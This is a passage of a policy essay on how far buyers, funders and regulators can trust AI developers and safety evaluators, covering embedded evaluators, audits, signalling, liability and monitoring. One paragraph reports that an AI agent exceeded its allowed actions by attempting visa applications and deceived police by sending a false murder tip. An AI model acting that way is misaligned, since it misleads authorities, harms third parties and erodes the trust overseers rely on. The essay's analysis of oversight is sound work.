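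Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but employees who have heard both accounts may still decide not to risk talking to evaluators.

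Redactions can leave a published conclusion that nobody else can check. In November METR reported, from a review that began before the embedded arrangement, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. One possible way to address both concerns is to let a second evaluator see the full evidence and state publicly whether it agrees with the first.

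There are also few evaluators. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, who objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR's six evaluators will have to choose what to read, and a company can hide an awkward document by producing many others.

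### From promises to audit laws

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and so is the White House accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A developer that found an evaluator troublesome could let their agreement lapse and hire another without breaking that pledge.

Laws could require developers to accept outside evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models calls on developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits of developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Illinois has since adopted an audit law, and California's legislators took up new auditing bills in 2026.

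A legal duty to undergo audits would stop developers from avoiding them altogether and give evaluators a steadier income. It would do less for evaluators' honesty if developers could still choose and pay them. Factories in Gujarat had to undergo audits, but the auditors they chose passed most of the plants that broke the law. Auditors became more truthful after factories could no longer choose them and someone began checking their readings.

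## How should a buyer, funder or regulator decide how far to rely on motivation?

Anyone who needs safety work done can trust the provider to do the parts nobody can check, or pay only for work that can be checked. The choice depends on how likely the provider is to share their aim and be able to do the work, and on how much damage a provider that lacks either would do.

### How sure does a buyer need to be?

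Suppose that trusting a sincere provider is worth 10 to the buyer. Trusting an insincere one costs 20, because the buyer then goes ahead with a dangerous model in the belief that somebody has tested it properly. A contract limited to verifiable work is worth 4 whoever signs it. (The numbers here and in the examples that follow are illustrative.) If p is the chance that the provider is sincere, trust is the better choice when

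10p − 20(1 − p) > 4

which means that p must be above 80%. A buyer who is 75% sure should take the contract, because trust would be worth only 2.5 on average.

More generally, suppose that trusting a sincere provider gains the buyer G, trusting an insincere one loses L, and the contract is worth V. Trust is then the better choice only if p, the probability that the provider is sincere, exceeds (V + L)/(G + L). With G at 10 and V at 4, this threshold depends heavily on L.

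| Loss from trusting an insincere provider | Chance of sincerity the buyer needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 100 | 95% |

A philanthropist funding speculative research is near the top of this table, since a bad grant mostly wastes money, while a regulator deciding whether to take a developer's word about a dangerous model is near the bottom. Better verification also increases how sure a buyer must be before choosing trust over a contract. If new tests made the contract worth 7 instead of 4, a buyer facing a loss of 20 would need to be 90% sure.

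### What a costly act reveals

A buyer can become more confident in a provider by looking at what it has given up. Suppose half of 100 providers are sincere, and 90% of the sincere ones and 30% of the others make a particular sacrifice. Then 45 sincere providers and 15 insincere ones make it, so a provider that does is 75% likely to be sincere, which is still short of 80%. If it also makes a second, independent sacrifice that sincere and insincere providers make at the same rates as the first, the probability rises to 90%, and trust becomes worth 7. A provider that declines to make the first sacrifice is only 12.5% likely to be sincere.

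Now suppose the rewards for pretending lead 60% of insincere providers to imitate the first act. Seeing the act then raises the chance that a provider is sincere only from 50% to 60%, and a buyer who trusted on that basis would lose 2 on average. Buyers can themselves cause this imitation by announcing which acts earn trust, which makes those acts worse evidence. An insincere provider that gains 5 from being trusted and loses 3 by performing the act will pretend. Sacrifices a provider made before anyone was rewarding them are more convincing.

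The second act also has to be independent of the first. If the insincere providers that faked the first would also fake the second, perhaps because the same publicity firm recommended both, the buyer learns almost nothing more from the second.

### Low pay and nonprofit status

Delfgaauw and Dur (2002), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, study low pay as a way to screen workers for motivation. They model an employer with one vacancy and workers who differ only in how much they enjoy the work. A lower wage discourages less motivated workers from applying, but because not everyone sees the advertisement, it also makes it more likely that nobody suitable applies.

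Suppose a high wage fills the post 95% of the time and half of those hired are motivated, while a low wage fills it 60% of the time and 80% are motivated. If a motivated employee is worth 10 and an unmotivated one is worth nothing, the two wages produce almost the same average value before subtracting pay, 4.75 and 4.8. If an unmotivated employee instead does damage of 20, the high wage produces −4.75 and the low wage 2.4. Low pay therefore makes most sense when an unmotivated employee is worse than an empty post.

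Unlike the workers in this model, real applicants differ in their alternatives, so accepting low pay is good evidence of commitment only from people who have better offers.

Applicants might instead prove their motivation directly, which would let the employer pay more and still hire motivated people. Delfgaauw and Dur find that this works only if the proof is hard to fake, since otherwise everyone would claim to be devoted. The employer must also promise a minimum wage in advance. Otherwise it will offer devoted applicants less because they would accept less, and those who foresee this won't apply. Similarly, a funder that cuts the budgets of groups that would obviously do the work anyway teaches committed groups to look less committed. It can avoid this by announcing the size of the grant in advance.

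Nonprofit status is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Choi's *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* models customers who cannot prove poor quality in court but can punish it by buying less. If the punishment is strong enough, nonprofit and for-profit firms provide the same quality on average. But a nonprofit's founder is less tempted to cheat, so customers don't need to punish her as severely, and even a completely selfish founder may earn more in the long run from a nonprofit than from a for-profit firm.

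Choi finds this more likely when spending on quality is less closely tied to results, which fairly describes safety testing. A buyer should therefore value nonprofit status mainly because it reduces the temptation to cut corners, and look elsewhere for evidence of the founder's character.

### Pledges, bad news and lost sales

When founders pledge to give away their shares, as Anthropic's founders have, the pledge suggests that they want more than wealth, but it may leave them just as keen on a high share price.

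A company's disclosure is good evidence of its motivation only if an insincere company would not have made it. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but an insincere company could have used it just as often. The filing also has 93 pages on risks, including risks to humanity's existence. But Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they list. They have good reason to, because investors may sue over a risk that a company hid. thezvi even thinks Anthropic played down the danger to look like a normal company.

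Specific admissions are more informative. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the visa forms were incomplete and the police system had marked the tip as spam, so outsiders might never have noticed. Anthropic disclosed the events months after they happened, apparently because it found them only when it searched old logs. The White House then ordered the leading developers to disclose all known incidents of this kind. The public should therefore hear about more incidents, but each disclosure is now weaker evidence of sincerity because staying quiet would defy an order.

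Giving up revenue can be the best evidence of a company's commitment to its mission, provided the company could have made the sale and had no commercial reason to refuse it. The amount given up matters less than how it compares with what the company gains by being trusted. A company that turns down $10 million in sales shortly before raising $10 billion from investors who admire its caution may have done so for financial gain.

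### Limiting the damage from misplaced trust

A buyer who cannot become more certain can still reduce the harm a mistake would cause, and so needs less certainty before relying on motivation. Each way of doing this guards against a different failure.

| Backup | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping control of key decisions | A provider that would make the wrong decision, whether from greed or from a different idea of safety | The buyer will sometimes overrule a provider that was right |
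| Weak incentives on measured tasks | Effort moving to whatever earns a bonus | An indifferent provider does very little |
| Relational sanctions, such as taking business elsewhere | A provider that takes the money and cuts corners | Careful providers suffer when they are unlucky |
| Liability | Harm to people outside the contract | Companies may withhold useful products |
| Competition among providers | Dependence on one biased or careless provider | Duplicated work and, among AI developers, a more dangerous race |

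Suppose the buyer in the first example keeps a veto over the release of a model. The veto halves the loss from an insincere provider to 10, but mistaken vetoes reduce the value of a sincere one from 10 to 9. The buyer now needs to be only 74% sure that the provider is sincere, so the single costly act that made the buyer 75% sure is just enough. If the buyer were so badly informed that its vetoes cut a sincere provider's value below 7.5, it would again need to be more than 80% sure.

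A funder can keep control by paying a grant in yearly instalments, because it can then stop paying without having to prove anything. Businesses that use AI can keep control in a similar way. *United States*, Tam's guide to the new American rules for developers and their customers, recommends limiting what an AI system has permission to do and keeping a way to switch off its autonomous functions.

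The American government has much less control. Bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous AI systems, but Tam notes that none has become law. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. It would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

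These limits would make it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons. But if a veto needs a judge's agreement, the government can use it only when it can prove its case, so the veto would do little about a model that merely needed another month of testing.

### Weak bonuses and long boycotts

A buyer who offers flat pay is relying on motivation. In the earlier two-task example, a motivated tester on flat pay put 0.2 into each kind of work, but a bonus of 0.3 made her abandon the unmeasured work. Suppose each unit of measured work is worth 1 to the buyer and each unit of unmeasured work is worth 2. Ignoring fixed wages, the buyer then gets 0.6 from a motivated tester on flat pay and nothing from an indifferent one. With bonus pay, the buyer gets 0.42 from the motivated tester and 0.21 from the indifferent one, after subtracting the bonus.

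Flat pay is therefore better if the tester is more than 54% likely to be motivated. If unmeasured work is worth 5 a unit, that threshold falls to 21%. The thresholds are low because an idle tester in this example wastes only her wage. They would be much higher if someone relied on her report when deciding to release a model.

The threat of a boycott works badly when results depend partly on luck. Suppose a careful evaluator misses a serious flaw in 5% of its jobs and a careless one in 20%, and carelessness saves 1 unit of money per job. A boycott after a missed flaw must cost the evaluator at least 6.7 units to deter carelessness, because carelessness raises the chance of a boycott by only 15 percentage points. If only one missed flaw in ten comes to light, the boycott must cost ten times as much. An evaluator that earns 1 unit per job would then have to lose 67 jobs, and a small one would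 probably close before losing that many.

The threat also improves safety work only if the customer wants the truth, which a developer may not.

### Making developers pay for the harm

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that a company was careless, which is hard when outsiders cannot tell how carefully it tested a model. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, though the injured person must still prove that the company's model caused the harm. Kahn compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, even if the owner took precautions.

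Some American politicians want broader liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal penalties for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

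Strict liability still fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose careless testing creates a 10% chance of damage worth 100, and careful testing would prevent it at a cost of 3. A company that could pay in full would expect to lose 10 through carelessness, so it would test carefully. A company with assets of 20 would expect to lose only 2, so it would not spend 3 on careful testing. Liability is therefore least effective against the catastrophes that worry people most. Kahn adds that strict liability could discourage open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

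### What market pressure and minimum standards can do

Nikita Tsoy's model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* helps show which work needs trust. A developer decides how much safety training to give its AI model, then bargains over the price with the businesses that use it. Those businesses bear the cost of accidents and can do further safety training themselves. Because they compete with one another for sales, they generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

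The developer may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost it 7 and be worth 1 to each of ten customers. If it can bargain for half of the total benefit, it gets 5 and skips the training, although the developer and its customers would together gain 3. Stronger competition among customers does not reliably solve this, since it also reduces the profits they use to pay for safety.

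In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, but very strict ones may drive the developer out of the market or stop businesses from using AI. Fines for accidents raise investment but reduce profits. Subsidies can raise both, but the government has to fund them.

Tsoy assumes the regulator can enforce its standards perfectly, and leaves out catastrophic risks. His example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Customers complain about mistakes like this, so market pressure and ordinary rules can mostly control them. They help much less with a rare danger that nobody has noticed yet.

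Competition among evaluators has a more direct benefit, because one may find a flaw that another misses. If two evaluators work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. The gain is smaller if they share methods or blind spots.

### Should a regulator assume the worst?

Askell and colleagues often analyse AI companies as if they cared only about profit, although they find this implausible. A regulator has good reason to plan on the same assumption, because its rules have to work for every developer, while a funder can pick one group it trusts. If each of five developers is 90% likely to be sincere, and their chances are independent, the chance that all five are sincere is 59%.

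Backups also protect against misplaced trust at a fairly small loss. The veto in the earlier example leaves the user of the provider 1 worse off if the provider is sincere and 10 better off if it is not. The veto is therefore worth having for someone who will rely on the provider anyway, unless they are more than 91% sure that the provider is sincere.

Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. A developer that gets no credit for holding back a model has one less reason to hold it back. A regulator can reduce this risk by applying the same basic rules to everyone and inspecting a developer less often after it has done well in surprise checks. The regulator also needs to plan for sincere developers, because one that fears a reckless rival may keep racing when a profit-seeker would stop.

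### Does checking people make them care less?

Many people object that devoted workers take monitoring as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them, which weakens the motivation it was meant to protect. Experiments have found that some people do less once an employer imposes controls, including people who had worked hard without them. But replications of the best-known laboratory experiment have mostly found smaller effects.

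*Is This Really Kneaded?* describes a test of this objection at a large German bakery chain. Staff named the checklists they considered most time-consuming and least useful, and the firm removed two of them from a randomly chosen half of its shops. The paper reports that sales rose and far fewer shop managers left, with no increase in measurable problems. The benefits came entirely from shops where regional managers had predicted that removing the checklists would help.

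The experiment is good evidence against pointless checks but weaker evidence against checking in general, since the firm removed only the checklists its staff valued least. A bakery also soon notices bad bread, whereas a safety tester's employer may never notice a careless test.

Monitoring may be worthwhile even if it reduces motivation. It could halve the loss from an insincere provider, as the veto did, but demoralise a sincere one so much that its value falls from 10 to 7. Monitoring would still be worthwhile for anyone less than 77% sure that the provider is sincere.

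How a principal imposes controls also matters. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports an experiment in which restrictions did less harm when they applied to everyone in advance than when a principal imposed them on a particular person. Yet principals were less willing to restrict people through general rules. A funder could therefore announce, before it chooses any grantees, that it will repeat a random tenth of each grantee's tests. A careful group would have little reason to feel insulted by this, and it would be much less hurtful than an inspection prompted by suspicion.
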